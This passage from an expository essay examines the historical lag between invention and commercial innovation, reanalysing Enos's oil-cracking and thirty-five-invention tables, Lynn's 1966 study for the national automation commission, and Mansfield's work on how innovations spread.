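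The history of cracking fits his assumptions poorly. Houdry's steps were not independent, since the Depression drained the money that paid for the engineering. The Fluid steps overlapped, which makes the lag shorter than the sum of their lengths. Engineers were designing a second model of the plant in May 1941, four months before the pilot plant began testing that model and a year before the first model opened.

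The spread of the lags is another difficulty. As independent steps are added, the spread of their total shrinks relative to its mean, because some long and short delays cancel out. If each step had a standard deviation equal to its mean, the total of 100 similar steps would have a standard deviation of only 10 per cent of its mean. For Enos's eleven inventions the figure is 57 per cent, about what three such steps would produce. This suggests that a few long steps dominated the lags, or that delays tended to occur together. Enos's varied starting points probably widened the spread as well.

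Enos plotted his eleven cases against a normal curve but admitted that the sample was too small to settle the question with confidence. A normal curve with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 6 puts about 4 per cent of lags below zero, meaning that the innovation came before the invention. This is a clear flaw in the theory, but one would expect fewer than one such lag among eleven cases. The cases are also not independent, because Burton and Dubbs each count twice with the same end date, and three of the inventions are versions of one idea from 1909. Enos acknowledged that the curve fitted the larger sample from many industries poorly.

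In a footnote, Enos considered how likely an invention is to become an innovation at all. The chances of success at each step multiply, because one failed step stops the whole project. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, all ten succeed only 35 per cent of the time. Enos noted that multiplying many random factors leads to a log-normal distribution, which is skewed towards high values. He could not test this on his cracking processes, because he had chosen them for being very successful. Gulf Refining's attempt to crack oil with aluminium chloride in 1915, for example, is not in the table. It raised the gasoline yield by 20 to 30 per cent, but recovering the catalyst cost too much for the process to spread.

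### The alpha and beta phases

To compare the alpha phase, up to first commercial use, with the beta phase of later improvement, Enos estimated how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital refiners needed to produce enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. Measuring output by transport instead of gallons gives credit for better gasoline as well as more of it. These are his figures for hours of labour:

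| Process | End of alpha phase | Later in the beta phase |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | Not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

By the lag studies' definition, Burton's process arrived in 1913. Over the next nine years, refiners cut its labour requirement by 84 per cent. The Tube and Tank process, which replaced it in 1922, at first needed about a third more labour per unit of output than the improved Burton stills. Houdry's process also at first needed slightly more labour than the thermal process it replaced. Refiners still gained from both new processes, which used less of the other inputs relative to labour.

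Labour per unit of output fell by a factor of 140 between 1913 and 1955. The improvements recorded within the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes multiply to a factor of about 34. The remaining factor of about four comes from the changes from one process to the next and any improvement to Houdry's process between 1938 and 1942. Over the whole period, the use of fuel fell by a factor of 14, raw material by four, and capital by two and a half.

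The economist Kenneth Arrow, who had attended the 1960 conference, later singled out Enos's finding that the improvements mattered as much as the innovations. In *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, Arrow (2012) compared it with the steady fall in the cost of building aircraft as manufacturers gained experience, and with Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip.

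The Fluid process kept improving long after Enos's figures end. In a later study, *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, he judged that in 1942 it had been no more profitable than existing processes, and that refiners realized its potential only through fifty years of improvements. In the 1960s, for instance, Mobil introduced zeolite catalysts, which produced more gasoline and less carbon. Two Baton Rouge units started in 1943 were still running in 1992, at more than five times their planned feed rate.

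The processes also spread at different speeds after their first use. Standard Oil of Indiana restricted the right to use Burton's patents, and in 1919, six years after his first stills went into production, cracked gasoline was only 16 per cent of American output. It reached 33 per cent in 1929. The Fluid process spread much faster, under wartime pressure and with firms licensing it from the start. By the end of the war, three years after the first unit opened, 20 American companies were running 34 units.

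## Enos's thirty-five inventions from many industries

Nine cracking processes could not show how long inventions took in other industries, so Enos added a second table to the same paper. It lists thirty-five products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography, the dry copying method used in Xerox machines. Enos chose them for "ease of access" to their dates. He measured each interval from "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" to the first commercial application or sale.

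Enos took the dates for twenty-three of the thirty-five inventions from the Jewkes book and the other twelve from business and industrial histories. Maclaurin's studies supplied the dates for radio, television and, in an article written with Arthur Bright, the fluorescent lamp. Paul Mantoux's history of the Industrial Revolution supplied the dates for five eighteenth-century British machines, and a journal article supplied those for the safety razor.

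The table is arranged here from the shortest lag to the longest. The last column, which is not in Enos's paper, sorts the cases into mechanical (M), chemical (C) and electrical (E):

| Product or process | Invention | First commercial use | Years | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freon refrigerants | 1930 | 1931 | 1 | C |
| Plexiglas | 1929 | 1932 | 3 | C |
| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 | C |
| Shell moulding (a way of casting metal) | 1941 | 1944 | 3 | M |
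| Long-playing record | 1945 | 1948 | 3 | E |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1783 | 4 | M |
| Spinning jenny | 1765 | 1770 | 5 | M |
| Magnetic recording | 1898 | 1903 | 5 | E |
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 | C |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1705 | 1711 | 6 | M |
| Water frame (a spinning machine) | 1767 | 1773 | 6 | M |
| Self-winding watch | 1922 | 1928 | 6 | M |
| Power steering | 1925 | 1931 | 6 | M |
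| Ball-point pen | 1938 | 1944 | 6 | M |
| Triode (an amplifying vacuum tube) | 1907 | 1914 | 7 | E |
| Titanium reduction | 1937 | 1944 | 7 | C |
| Wireless telegraph | 1889 | 1897 | 8 | E |
| Wireless telephone | 1900 | 1908 | 8 | E |
| Hardening of fats | 1901 | 1909 | 8 | C |
| Radio oscillator | 1912 | 1920 | 8 | E |
| Safety razor | 1895 | 1904 | 9 | M |
| Turbo-jet engine (von Ohain) | 1934 | 1944 | 10 | M |
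| Watt's steam engine | 1764 | 1775 | 11 | M |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 | C |
| Terylene (polyester fibre) | 1941 | 1953 | 12 | C |
| Radar | 1922 | 1935 | 13 | E |
| Xerography | 1937 | 1950 | 13 | E |
| Crease-resistant fabrics | 1918 | 1932 | 14 | C |
| Jet engine (Whittle) | 1929 | 1943 | 14 | M |
| Television | 1919 | 1941 | 22 | E |
| Electric precipitation (removing dust from gases) | 1884 | 1909 | 25 | E |
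| Zipper | 1891 | 1918 | 27 | M |
| Cotton picker | 1889 | 1942 | 53 | M |
| Gyro-compass | 1852 | 1908 | 56 | M |
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 | 1938 | 79 | E |

Enos warned that some of the dates might be wrong and that the list was far from comprehensive. Some technologies also take up more than one row, with four rows for the early history of radio, three for cotton spinning, and two each for the steam engine and the jet engine.

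### Three cases with 39 per cent of the years

The 35 lags add up to 477 years, so their mean is 13.6 years, the figure that Enos printed and Mansfield later used. Enos gave a standard deviation of 16.3 years (the usual sample formula gives 16.7) but no median.

The median lag is 8 years. Twenty-two of the thirty-five inventions reached the market in ten years or less, seven took between 11 and 14, and six took more than twenty. Only eight lags fall in the "ten to fifteen years" that people quote, and twenty-one are shorter.

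The fluorescent lamp, the gyro-compass and the cotton picker together account for 188 of the 477 years, or 39 per cent. Enos reported a mean of 11.6 years and a standard deviation of 12.3 without the lamp, though his table gives 11.7 and 12.4. He did not try leaving out the other two. Without all three, the mean is 9.0 years, the standard deviation 6.2 and the median 7.5.

The median interval hardly changes when parts of the table are left out. It is 8 years for both the twenty-three cases from the Jewkes book and the twelve from other histories, with means of 13.2 and 14.4 years respectively. Dropping the eighteenth-century machines raises the overall mean to 14.8 years and leaves the median at 8.

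The long cases also affect the comparison with oil refining. Without the three longest, the standard deviation for the larger table is almost the same as the corrected figure of 6.0 years for Enos's eleven cracking inventions, although he concluded that lags varied less in refining than in industry as a whole. Cracking appears slightly faster than other industries by the mean (10.5 or 12.1 years against 13.6) but slower by the median (11 or 13 years against 8).

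Enos remarked that a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 16.3 were unlikely for a normal distribution. A normal distribution with those values would put about a fifth of the lags, or seven of the thirty-five, below zero.

A log-normal curve, which treats the logarithms of the lags as normally distributed, fits much better. On that scale, the lags centre on their geometric mean of 8.8 years, and one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing by about 2.5. About two-thirds of lags should then fall between 3.6 and 21.5 years, and 24 of the 35 do. The curve implies a mean of 13.1 years, close to the actual mean.

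Enos mentioned the log-normal distribution only when discussing whether an invention succeeds, but it would also describe the lags if delays multiplied instead of adding up. A shortage of money might lengthen all the remaining work by half instead of adding a fixed two years. Thirty-five cases are too few to establish that delays work this way. Even a log-normal distribution would produce only about one lag above fifty years, and the table has three, which is a reason to check how Enos dated them.

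### Dating the longest cases

The fluorescent lamp of 1938 was a glass tube containing argon and a small drop of mercury. An electric discharge between heated electrodes made the mercury vapour emit ultraviolet light, which a fluorescent coating inside the glass converted into visible light. The lamp was designed for ordinary circuits of 110 to 125 volts.

Enos dated the invention of the fluorescent lamp from the work of the French physicist Edmond Becquerel. According to Bright (1949), in *The Electric-Lamp Industry*, Becquerel described electric discharge tubes containing luminescent solids in a paper of 1859 and a book of 1867, and suggested sticking a thin layer of such material to the inside of the glass. He had made a lamp and proposed the coating that manufacturers eventually used, but the lamp gave little light for the power it consumed and soon failed. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman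 (1969), in *Fluorescent Lighting*, call it "a crude and inefficient device".

The main missing part was a discharge tube that would run efficiently at household voltage. Bright credits the first suitable tube to the Berlin engineers Friedrich Meyer, Hans Spanner and Edmund Germer, who applied for a German patent in 1926. Their design used an inert gas, mercury vapour and hot electrodes, and they proposed adding fluorescent materials. Bright judges that all the major features of the commercial lamp were known by 1927.

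Under Enos's rule, an invention dates from when someone conceived the product in substantially its commercial form, which points to 1926 and a lag of 12 years. General Electric's engineers did not learn of the Berlin patent until their own lamp was on the market, which weakens the case for that date, but the rule does not require the developers to have known about the earlier invention.

For about nine of those 12 years, nobody made a serious attempt to develop the lamp commercially. The leading manufacturers were satisfied with the incandescent bulb, and smaller American firms lacked the money and technical staff to compete with them. General Electric began serious work on it in 1935, after the physicist Arthur Compton, one of its consultants, wrote from Europe that fluorescent lighting was the lighting of the future. Within six weeks its engineers had a lamp more efficient than any earlier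 lamp of its type. Development up to the commercial stage cost the company's lamp department $170,200.

The gyro-compass has a similar problem. In 1852 Léon Foucault used a gyroscope, a spinning wheel in a movable frame, to demonstrate the rotation of the earth. He also showed that if the frame keeps the wheel from moving in one direction, the wheel's axis will point to geographic north and return there when disturbed. Broelmann (2002) notes that Foucault made his predictions about the gyroscope from experiments alone. As Jewkes and colleagues explain, the later compass relied on Foucault's discovery, so he had the principle half a century before the compass.

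He had not built an instrument for ships, which had less need of one in 1852. Navigators could correct a magnetic compass for the effect of an iron hull but not for the effect of electrical equipment, which was worst in warships and submarines. The German inventor Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe patented a ship's gyro-compass in 1904, and Sherwood (2023), in *Anschütz-Kaempfe Invents the First Practical Gyrocompass*, dates the first practical instrument to 1906. The lag from the patent to Enos's date of 1908 is four years, compared with 56 years from 1852.

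The cotton picker fits Enos's rule better. Angus Campbell, whom Enos credits with inventing it in 1889, tried to pick cotton with spindles, but his machines failed. The machine that finally succeeded, International Harvester's H-10-H of 1942, used the same basic mechanism. It too had barbed spindles, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Experimental Cotton Harvester*. The company had bought the rights to Campbell's patents.

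Cotton was hard to pick by machine partly because its bolls ripen at different times. A machine has to pick the same field repeatedly without damaging the plants, and it must not gather too many leaves with the cotton, as Invention & Technology's *Cotton Picker* explains. International Harvester also tried machines with hoses. In a 1924 contest near Dallas, one of these machines, with a man on each of its four hoses, fell more than 50 yards behind a single field hand within an hour, and the field hand's cotton was cleaner. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes him as an experienced picker who could gather up to 400 pounds a day.

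Economic and social conditions added to the delay caused by engineering problems, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* links growers' eventual demand for a machine to the departure of black sharecroppers for defence jobs in the North. Inventors had been patenting cotton harvesters since 1850 and took out more than 1,800 patents over the following century. The lag would be 92 years if counted from the first patent, so 53 years is a fair figure for an invention that really was slow to reach the market.

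The zipper, at 27 years, lies between these cases. Whitcomb Judson's first design, for which he sought a patent in 1891, was a row of separate two-part fasteners, intended for shoes among other uses. The wearer closed them by hand or with a movable guide. Petroski, a historian of engineering, writes that this design would have changed how manufacturers made shoes, whereas Judson's second could be laced into existing ones. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, in *Zip Fastener*, credit a later inventor with making the device practical, so part of the 27 years was spent redesigning it.

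If the lamp is dated from 1926 and the gyro-compass from 1904, the mean for the thirty-five inventions falls from 13.6 years to 10.2, while the median stays at 8.

Enos's dates for these two inventions would fit the looser rule he applied to cracking, where he looked for the inventions that "first revealed the general ideas". He did not apply that rule throughout the larger table. He dated one jet engine from Frank Whittle in 1929, which gave a lag of 14 years. If he had dated it from the jet-driven model helicopter of 1842 that Gilfillan used, the lag would have been 101 years and the mean for the whole table would have been 16.1 years.

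Some of the shorter lags are doubtful as well. Enos dated the invention of crease-resistant fabrics to 1918, and Klein dated it to 1929. Both relied on the Jewkes histories and ended the interval in 1932, but Enos's lag is 14 years and Klein's is three. Enos ended the titanium lag in 1944 with the United States Bureau of Mines, whose pilot plant was running by 1946. Du Pont introduced the metal commercially in 1948, which would make the lag 11 years instead of seven.

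Xerography took 13 years to reach its first sale according to Enos's dates, and 21 to 23 years to reach its first break-even year according to Klein's.

### Mechanical, chemical and electronic inventions

Enos knew that combining different industries and periods could bias his average. In a footnote he wrote the lag as a constant plus a random error, y = a + u. If part of the error depends on something identifiable, such as the industry or the size of the market, that factor belongs in the equation as a separate term. He did not estimate such an equation, but remarked that, "looking casually at the data", mechanical innovations seemed to take the least time, chemical and pharmaceutical ones came next, and electronic ones took the most.

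He did not say which cases belonged to which class. The grouping in the last column of the table gives these results:

| Type | Cases | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 15 | 14.8 | 6 |
| Chemical and pharmaceutical | 9 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Electrical and electronic | 11 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Mechanical, without the eighteenth-century machines | 10 | 19.0 | 9.5 |

The medians of the three full groups follow Enos's order, but they are only a year apart, and reclassifying one doubtful case can reverse the first two. Shell moulding casts metal in thin moulds of sand and resin, so it could count as chemical. Moving it to the chemical group raises the mechanical median to 7.5 years and lowers the chemical median to 6. The chemical group has by far the shortest mean interval.

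The mechanical group's median is also low because of the steam engines and spinning machines. Without those five inventions, the group is the slowest of the three on both measures. Mechanical invention therefore looks fast in this table largely because of eighteenth-century British inventions, so the group's median is a poor guide to the speed of a mechanical invention in 1920.

The evidence that electronic inventions were slowest is no stronger. The lamp accounts for 79 of the electrical group's 191 years. A narrower group of six (the four radio inventions, television and radar) has a mean of 11 years, well below the mechanical mean, and a median of 8.

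The short chemical lags agree with Klein's median of 8 years, but this is weak confirmation because seven of the nine chemical cases here are also in his table. Still, none of the nine took longer than 14 years, while both other groups include several lags above 20 years.

### Inventors who developed their own ideas

Enos also thought the lag was shorter when an inventor tried to bring the product to market than when he merely revealed the general concept, but he gave no figures. One rough test is to compare the five inventions first sold by a firm bearing the inventor's name with the other thirty. The five are Gillette's razor, Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Watt's steam engine, Vickers's power steering and Harwood's self-winding watch. Their mean lag is 7.4 years and their median 6, against 14.7 and 8 for the others.

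The difference is in the direction Enos described, but it doesn't show that inventors develop ideas faster than other people do. An inventor can start a business only while he is alive and able to work, so a lag as long as the gyro-compass's 56 years could hardly occur in the first group. The second group also includes inventions that their inventors tried and failed to develop. Campbell built cotton pickers himself, but they did not work, so the table lists International Harvester as the innovator.

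Enos's dating adds to the difference. When one person had the idea and another sold the product, he sometimes dated the invention from the scientific principle, as he did with Foucault, but when the inventor ran the business, Enos was more likely to start from work on the product itself. Redating the lamp to 1926 and the gyro-compass to 1904 lowers the mean for the other thirty to 10.7 years and removes more than half of the gap.

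Inventors in company laboratories fit neither of Enos's two descriptions, because they don't start a business or leave the idea for strangers to find. At least four inventions in the table came from such laboratories: Freon (1 year), DDT (3), nylon (11) and crease-resistant fabrics (14). Their mean interval is 7.3 years, about the same as for the five inventors who had their own firms.

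## Lynn's twenty innovations for the national automation commission

In Enos's list, the fluorescent lamp took 79 years to reach the market, but General Electric did its serious work on it in the last three. *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology* (Lynn, 1966) measured the wait before development separately from the development itself. It dated twenty major innovations and split each interval at the point where somebody committed money to a commercial version.

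### How the commission used the study

Lynn did this work for the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in 1964. The first item in the commission's mandate, according to its report *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), was to assess the past effects of technological change and its "current and prospective role and pace". The law limited the question to the next ten years and gave the commission one year to answer it.

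The fourteen members included Robert Solow, whose work on growth had helped interest economists in the lag, the union leader Walter Reuther, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM also took part, but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made and sold them.

The commission ordered studies on most of the major points in its report. Lynn's is on pages 27 to 91 of the second appendix volume, *The employment impact of technological change* (1966). The commissioners published the studies because they thought them valuable, but added that "we endorse the findings of none".

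The commission still relied on Lynn in its first chapter, which rejected the claim that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It had no direct way to measure the speed of technological change, so it looked first at output per man-hour in the private economy, which had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1947 and 1965. Lynn's lags were its second kind of evidence. It concluded that the pace of change had increased without any sharp break, though it conceded that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive".

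The commission described the shorter lags as "quite consistent" with the productivity figures. They are, but productivity is weak evidence of how long the lag is. Shortening the lag brings the benefits of inventions forward, but it speeds up growth only while the lag is still falling. Suppose inventors make one important invention a year, and the lag falls by ten years over two decades. Thirty inventions then reach the market in those two decades instead of twenty, and afterwards the rate returns to one a year. Steady growth is equally compatible with a constant lag of 14 years or 37.

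In summarizing Lynn, the commission also made his averages sound firmer than they were. It called them the "typical" times, although they are means, not medians. It wrote that major discoveries "may wait as long as 14 years" for even small-scale commercial use, but 14 years was Lynn's mean for the post-war period, so unless every case took the same time, some took longer. Mansfield had supplied roughly the same average from a separate sample.

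The report prints only these averages and does not name the twenty innovations or give the sources of their dates, so readers can't redate a doubtful case as they can with Enos's list. A library catalogue files Lynn's study under electronics, plastics, aluminium, titanium, magnesium, food, pharmaceuticals, communications, transport and automation. These headings give some idea of the study's range, but some may not match any of the twenty innovations.

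### Incubation and commercial development

The commission defines Lynn's two stages in the notes to its table. The incubation period runs from the "basic discovery and establishment of technical feasibility" to the start of commercial development. Commercial development starts when someone recognizes the commercial potential and commits funds to "a reasonably well-defined commercial objective". It ends when the innovation enters the market as a product or goes into commercial use as a process.

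Each of Lynn's starting points combines two events that can be years apart. Burton saw the value of cracking oil under pressure before anyone would pay for full-size stills, so read literally, Lynn's definition starts his commercial development only when the money came. The start of incubation is harder to date. For the fluorescent lamp it could be 1859 or 1926, and General Electric's development ran from 1935 to 1938. Development therefore takes 3 years either way, but incubation takes either 76 years or 9, for a total of 79 or 12.

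These are the averages the commission printed, with a last column added to show how much of each total was incubation:

| Group | Incubation (mean years) | Commercial development (mean years) | Total (mean years) | Incubation as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Period** | | | | |
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 81% |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 67% |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 64% |
| **Market** | | | | |
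| Consumer | 13 | 7 | 20 | 65% |
| Industrial | 28 | 6 | 34 | 82% |
| **Source of development funds** | | | | |
| Private industry | 24 | 7 | 31 | 77% |
| Federal government | 12 | 7 | 19 | 63% |

Only the post-war average, 14 years, fits the phrase "ten to fifteen years". The other six totals run from 19 to 37.

Incubation made up most of the lag in every group, whatever the period, market or source of funding. Commercial development took between five and eight years on average. The total lag was 23 years shorter in 1945–64 than in 1885–1919, and incubation accounts for 21 of those years. Average development time rose from seven years to eight before falling to five, although the commission reported that every step had accelerated.

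The better-documented cases in Enos's work look similar once they had funding. Houdry's process went into use five years after he and the Vacuum Oil Company formed a joint company, and the Fluid process took four years from the start of its main development work. Lynn's development figures are therefore more relevant than his totals for an invention that already has a committed backer.

Consumer innovations took 20 years to reach the market, compared with 34 for industrial ones. The entire advantage came during incubation, as commercial development took a year longer for consumer innovations. Federally funded innovations took 19 years, compared with 31 for privately funded ones. This difference also came entirely from incubation, as development took seven years with either kind of funding. If federal funding made a difference, it did so because the government committed itself to an idea earlier.

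Federal funding may have made no difference to the lag. The federal government paid for little industrial research before the Second World War, so the federally funded cases probably come mostly from the later periods, when Lynn found shorter lags for innovations in general. An even mixture of average cases from 1920–44 and 1945–64 would have 12.5 years of incubation and 6.5 of development, or 19 years in all, almost exactly the commission's figures for federally funded innovations. The commission's table does not break down the funding groups by period, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of federal money from the effect of date.

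### Why the overall mean must be at least 20 years

The commission gave neither an average for all twenty innovations nor the number of cases in each group, which is needed to calculate that average exactly. But the average must lie between the lowest and highest group means.

If every innovation was either a consumer or an industrial one, the overall mean is a weighted average of 20 and 34 years. With a share *w* of consumer cases, it equals

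20*w* + 34(1 − *w*).

The averages for the market groups put the overall mean between 20 and 34 years, whatever share of the innovations each group had. If every innovation had either private or federal development funds, the averages for those two groups put the overall mean between 19 and 31 years. Both ranges describe the same twenty innovations, so the overall mean is between 20 and 31 years. The averages for the three periods allow anything from 14 to 37 years and do not narrow the range. Since the printed figures are whole numbers, either limit could be off by about half a year.

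Where the overall mean falls within that range depends on the missing counts. If five of the twenty innovations were federally funded, the mean would be 28 years. If ten were, it would be 25, as it would be with equal numbers of innovations in the three periods. Nearly all the uncertainty concerns incubation, because development averaged seven years for both sources of funds and therefore about seven years overall.

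The argument fails if some innovations belong to neither group or to both. For instance, a product might have had both private and federal money, and Lynn could have left it out of the comparison or counted it in both groups. Suppose two groups each have their own innovation with a lag of zero years, and both include the same innovation with a lag of 100 years. Each group has a mean lag of 50 years, but the mean for the three innovations is about 33.

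If the groups divide the sample cleanly, the mean is at least five years above the top of "ten to fifteen" and well above the mean of 13.6 years that Enos found for his thirty-five inventions. Only Lynn's post-war cases support the ten-to-fifteen-year figure.

### How much a few cases can support

The twenty innovations are divided among three periods, an average of fewer than seven per period. The commission's table gives no medians, ranges or standard deviations, so readers can't tell how much the lags varied within a group.

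With so few cases, one slow innovation can raise a group's average lag by several years. If the post-war group had six innovations, their lags totaled about 84 years, an average of about 14. If one of them had taken 39 years, as silicones did in Klein's table, the other five would have averaged nine. In the earliest period, the lags of seven innovations averaging 37 years would total 259 years. If one had taken 79 years, as the fluorescent lamp did by Enos's dating, the other six would have averaged 30.

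Enos's data give a rough idea of how much chance might matter. The standard deviation of his thirty-five lags was 16.7 years. If Lynn's lags varied as much, and his cases were a random sample, the mean of six would typically miss the true mean by about 7 years. The difference between two such means would typically be off by nearly 10 years, about the same as the gap between Lynn's averages for 1920–44 and 1945–64. Without his three longest cases, however, Enos's standard deviation was only 6.2 years. If Lynn's lags varied that little, the typical error in the difference would be less than 4 years, and a gap of 10 would be hard to put down to chance. The commission did not report how much Lynn's lags varied, so it is unclear which estimate fits his data better.

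Lynn's cases were not a random sample. They were "major" innovations that had all reached the market. An idea that still had no backer in 1965 could not be included, because it had no end date.

### The date that decides the period

Most of the discoveries behind the "1945–64" group of innovations were probably made before that period. According to the commission's note, commercial development of the twenty innovations started between 1885 and 1950. The post-war group had an average incubation period of nine years, so its average discovery date is 1941 at the latest. The same calculation gives 1889 at the latest for the earliest group.

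The table does not show which date Lynn used to assign an innovation to a period, but it cannot have been the date of discovery. An invention discovered in 1945 or later, with development under way by 1950, could have had at most five years of incubation, but the post-war average is nine. He must have used either the start of development or the introduction to the market. If he used the start of development, the last group covers only 1945 to 1950, despite its label.

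Enos's thirty-five inventions show how much this choice can affect an average. Leaving out the five eighteenth-century machines, they can be sorted into Lynn's periods by the date of first commercial use or by the date of invention:

| Period | Sorted by first use: cases | Mean (median), years | Sorted by invention: cases | Mean (median), years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 9 | 17.0 (8) | 11 | 15.4 (8) |
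| 1920–44 | 18 | 14.7 (7.5) | 15 | 7.5 (6) |
| 1945 or later | 3 | 9.3 (12) | 1 | 3 (3) |

Sorting the cases by date of invention leaves out three inventions from before 1885. The mean for 1920–44 is 14.7 years when the cases are sorted by first use and 7.5 when they are sorted by invention, mainly because the cotton picker and the fluorescent lamp reached the market in those years but began much earlier. Sorting by first use also makes the mean fall from each period to the next, although the median is higher in the last period than in the first. A few very old ideas in the earlier groups can therefore produce a series of falling means, which is all the commission printed for Lynn.

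Gilfillan's and Klein's lists stop at a certain year, so they lack recent inventions that were slow to reach the market. Sorting by either of the two dates Lynn could have used avoids this problem. Lynn's innovations had all finished incubating by 1950, so this kind of cut-off did not shorten the nine-year incubation average in the same way.

The five-year development average for the post-war group is more open to bias. If Lynn sorted by the start of development, a project begun in 1950 had about fifteen years to reach the market and become important enough for him to call it major. Slower projects would be missing, making the average too short. If he sorted by market introduction, quick projects would be missing and the average would be too long. For example, a product developed from 1947 to 1955 could be in the sample, but one developed from 1952 to 1955 could not, because its development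 started after 1950.

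## Mansfield's fourteen years and his own measurements

The commission also cited Edwin Mansfield on the lag. It reported that he had surveyed twelve innovations in four industries and put the average time between invention and innovation "in his sample" at about 14 years, which it considered close to Lynn's results. The 14 years probably did not come from Mansfield's twelve cases. This matters because two economists who reach similar averages from separate cases are more convincing than one.

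### Measured or borrowed

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress illustrated Mansfield's findings with a chart of twelve curves, based on an article he had written for the National Science Foundation in 1961. Each curve starts in the year a firm first introduced the innovation and shows the percentage of major firms that had adopted it by each later year. The lag between invention and innovation ends in the year the curve starts, and the commission printed no dates of invention, so readers could not calculate the lag from the chart.

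The mean for Enos's thirty-five inventions, 13.6 years, rounds to 14. Mansfield very likely knew the figure, because he commented on another paper in the volume where it appeared. He also used no average of his own when he discussed the whole interval in a survey chapter for Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues' *Technological Innovation* (1975), citing instead Lynn's finding that the interval had become much shorter since the Second World War.

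The match could still be a coincidence. If lags vary as much as they do in Enos's list, the mean of twelve cases will typically differ from the true mean by about five years. Even if the true mean were exactly 13.6 years, the mean of a separate sample of twelve would round to 14 only about one time in twelve. Lynn's post-war average was also 14 years.

Mansfield may have dated the twelve inventions in *Technological change: Measurement, determinants, and diffusion*, his study for the commission, printed after Lynn's in the second appendix volume. If the study lists invention dates, the commission described his figure correctly, and the 14 years is an independent estimate, since none of his twelve innovations is among Enos's thirty-five. If it doesn't, Mansfield more likely quoted Enos's average and the commission mistook it for his own result. In that case, the commission was comparing Lynn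 with Enos, and anyone who treats both Enos and Mansfield as evidence for a lag of about 14 years is counting the same cases twice.

The origin of the phrase "ten to fifteen years" is uncertain too. Mansfield may have coined it when he reviewed the earlier estimates in the late 1960s, but the commission did not use it in its chapter on the pace of change. A reviewer could easily have arrived at it from the earlier averages, since Enos printed means of 11.0 and 12.8 years for oil refining and 13.6 for his larger list, and Lynn's post-war mean was 14. If the phrase came from these figures, it gives the range of the averages and is a poor guide to how much the lag varied between individual inventions.

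### How twelve innovations spread

The twelve innovations Mansfield studied were mostly new kinds of equipment. The coal mining innovations were the shuttle car, the trackless mobile loader and the continuous mining machine. In steel, he studied the by-product coke oven, the continuous wide-strip mill and continuous annealing. The brewing innovations were the tin container, the high-speed bottle filler and the pallet-loading machine. On the railways, he studied the diesel locomotive, centralized traffic control and the car retarder, a device that slows wagons in a marshalling yard.

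For each one he asked how quickly other firms followed the first user. The economist Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that important innovations took five to ten years on average to spread to half the firms in an industry. The commission gave a range of 1 to 15 years for the twelve and added that Mansfield had found only "a slight and unclear tendency" for innovations to spread faster than in the past.

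Mansfield's explanation starts with the firms that have not yet adopted. He assumed that the fraction of them that adopts in a given period depends on how many firms already use the innovation, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. Each new user gives the others more experience to learn from, so the hold-outs become readier to adopt as time goes on. But there are also fewer of them left. With some simplifying assumptions, this leads to the logistic equation:

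rate of change of *p* = *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of firms that have adopted, and *b* measures how fast the innovation spreads. Suppose *b* is 0.5 a year. When 10 per cent of firms have adopted, new adopters appear at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent of the industry a year. The rate peaks at 12.5 per cent when half the firms have adopted. It falls back to 4.5 per cent when 90 per cent have adopted, because few firms are left to persuade. The share of adopters plotted against time forms an S-shaped curve. In this example it takes 4.4 years to go from 10 to 50 per cent and another 4.4 to reach 90.

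Mansfield then tried to explain why *b* differed between innovations. Profitability and the size of the investment accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation. The durability of the old equipment, the growth of the adopting firms and the business cycle did not improve the explanation. With so few innovations, two variables can fit well partly by luck, but the result makes sense because a firm hurries to install a machine that is cheap and pays for itself quickly.

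Metcalfe accepts the general approach but doubts that *b* stays constant. The innovation usually improves while it spreads, as Burton's cracking process did, and the makers of the older technology may improve theirs in response. Suppliers may also be unable to build the new machines fast enough, which keeps the price up. Many actual curves rise more steeply at the start than a logistic curve does, and start to slow before half the eventual users have adopted.

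"Half the firms" can also overstate how widely an innovation was used, because the chart counts a firm from the year it first used the innovation on any scale. A railway with a single diesel locomotive counts as an adopter. In a later study of 30 randomly chosen American railroads, Mansfield found that more than 70 per cent took over eight years to change completely to diesel, and 10 per cent took more than 14 years. The commission noted that steam and diesel locomotives had existed side by side for at least three decades.

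In its summary, the commission nevertheless allowed "perhaps another 5 years" between the first commercial use of a major discovery and a large effect on the economy. Five years is the low end of Mansfield's average range for how long it took half the firms to make any use of an innovation.

### How money shortens development

Mansfield later measured how long firms took to bring products to market. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the time and cost of new products in the chemical, machinery and electronics industries. They divided the work into stages, starting with the firm's applied research, so their figures leave out any years between an invention and a company taking it up.

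Mansfield reprinted the averages in his chapter for Kelly and colleagues. All the figures are percentages of the total for a project:

| Stage | Cost, all industries | Time, all industries | Time, chemicals | Time, machinery | Time, electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 10 | 29 | 62 | 11 | 13 |
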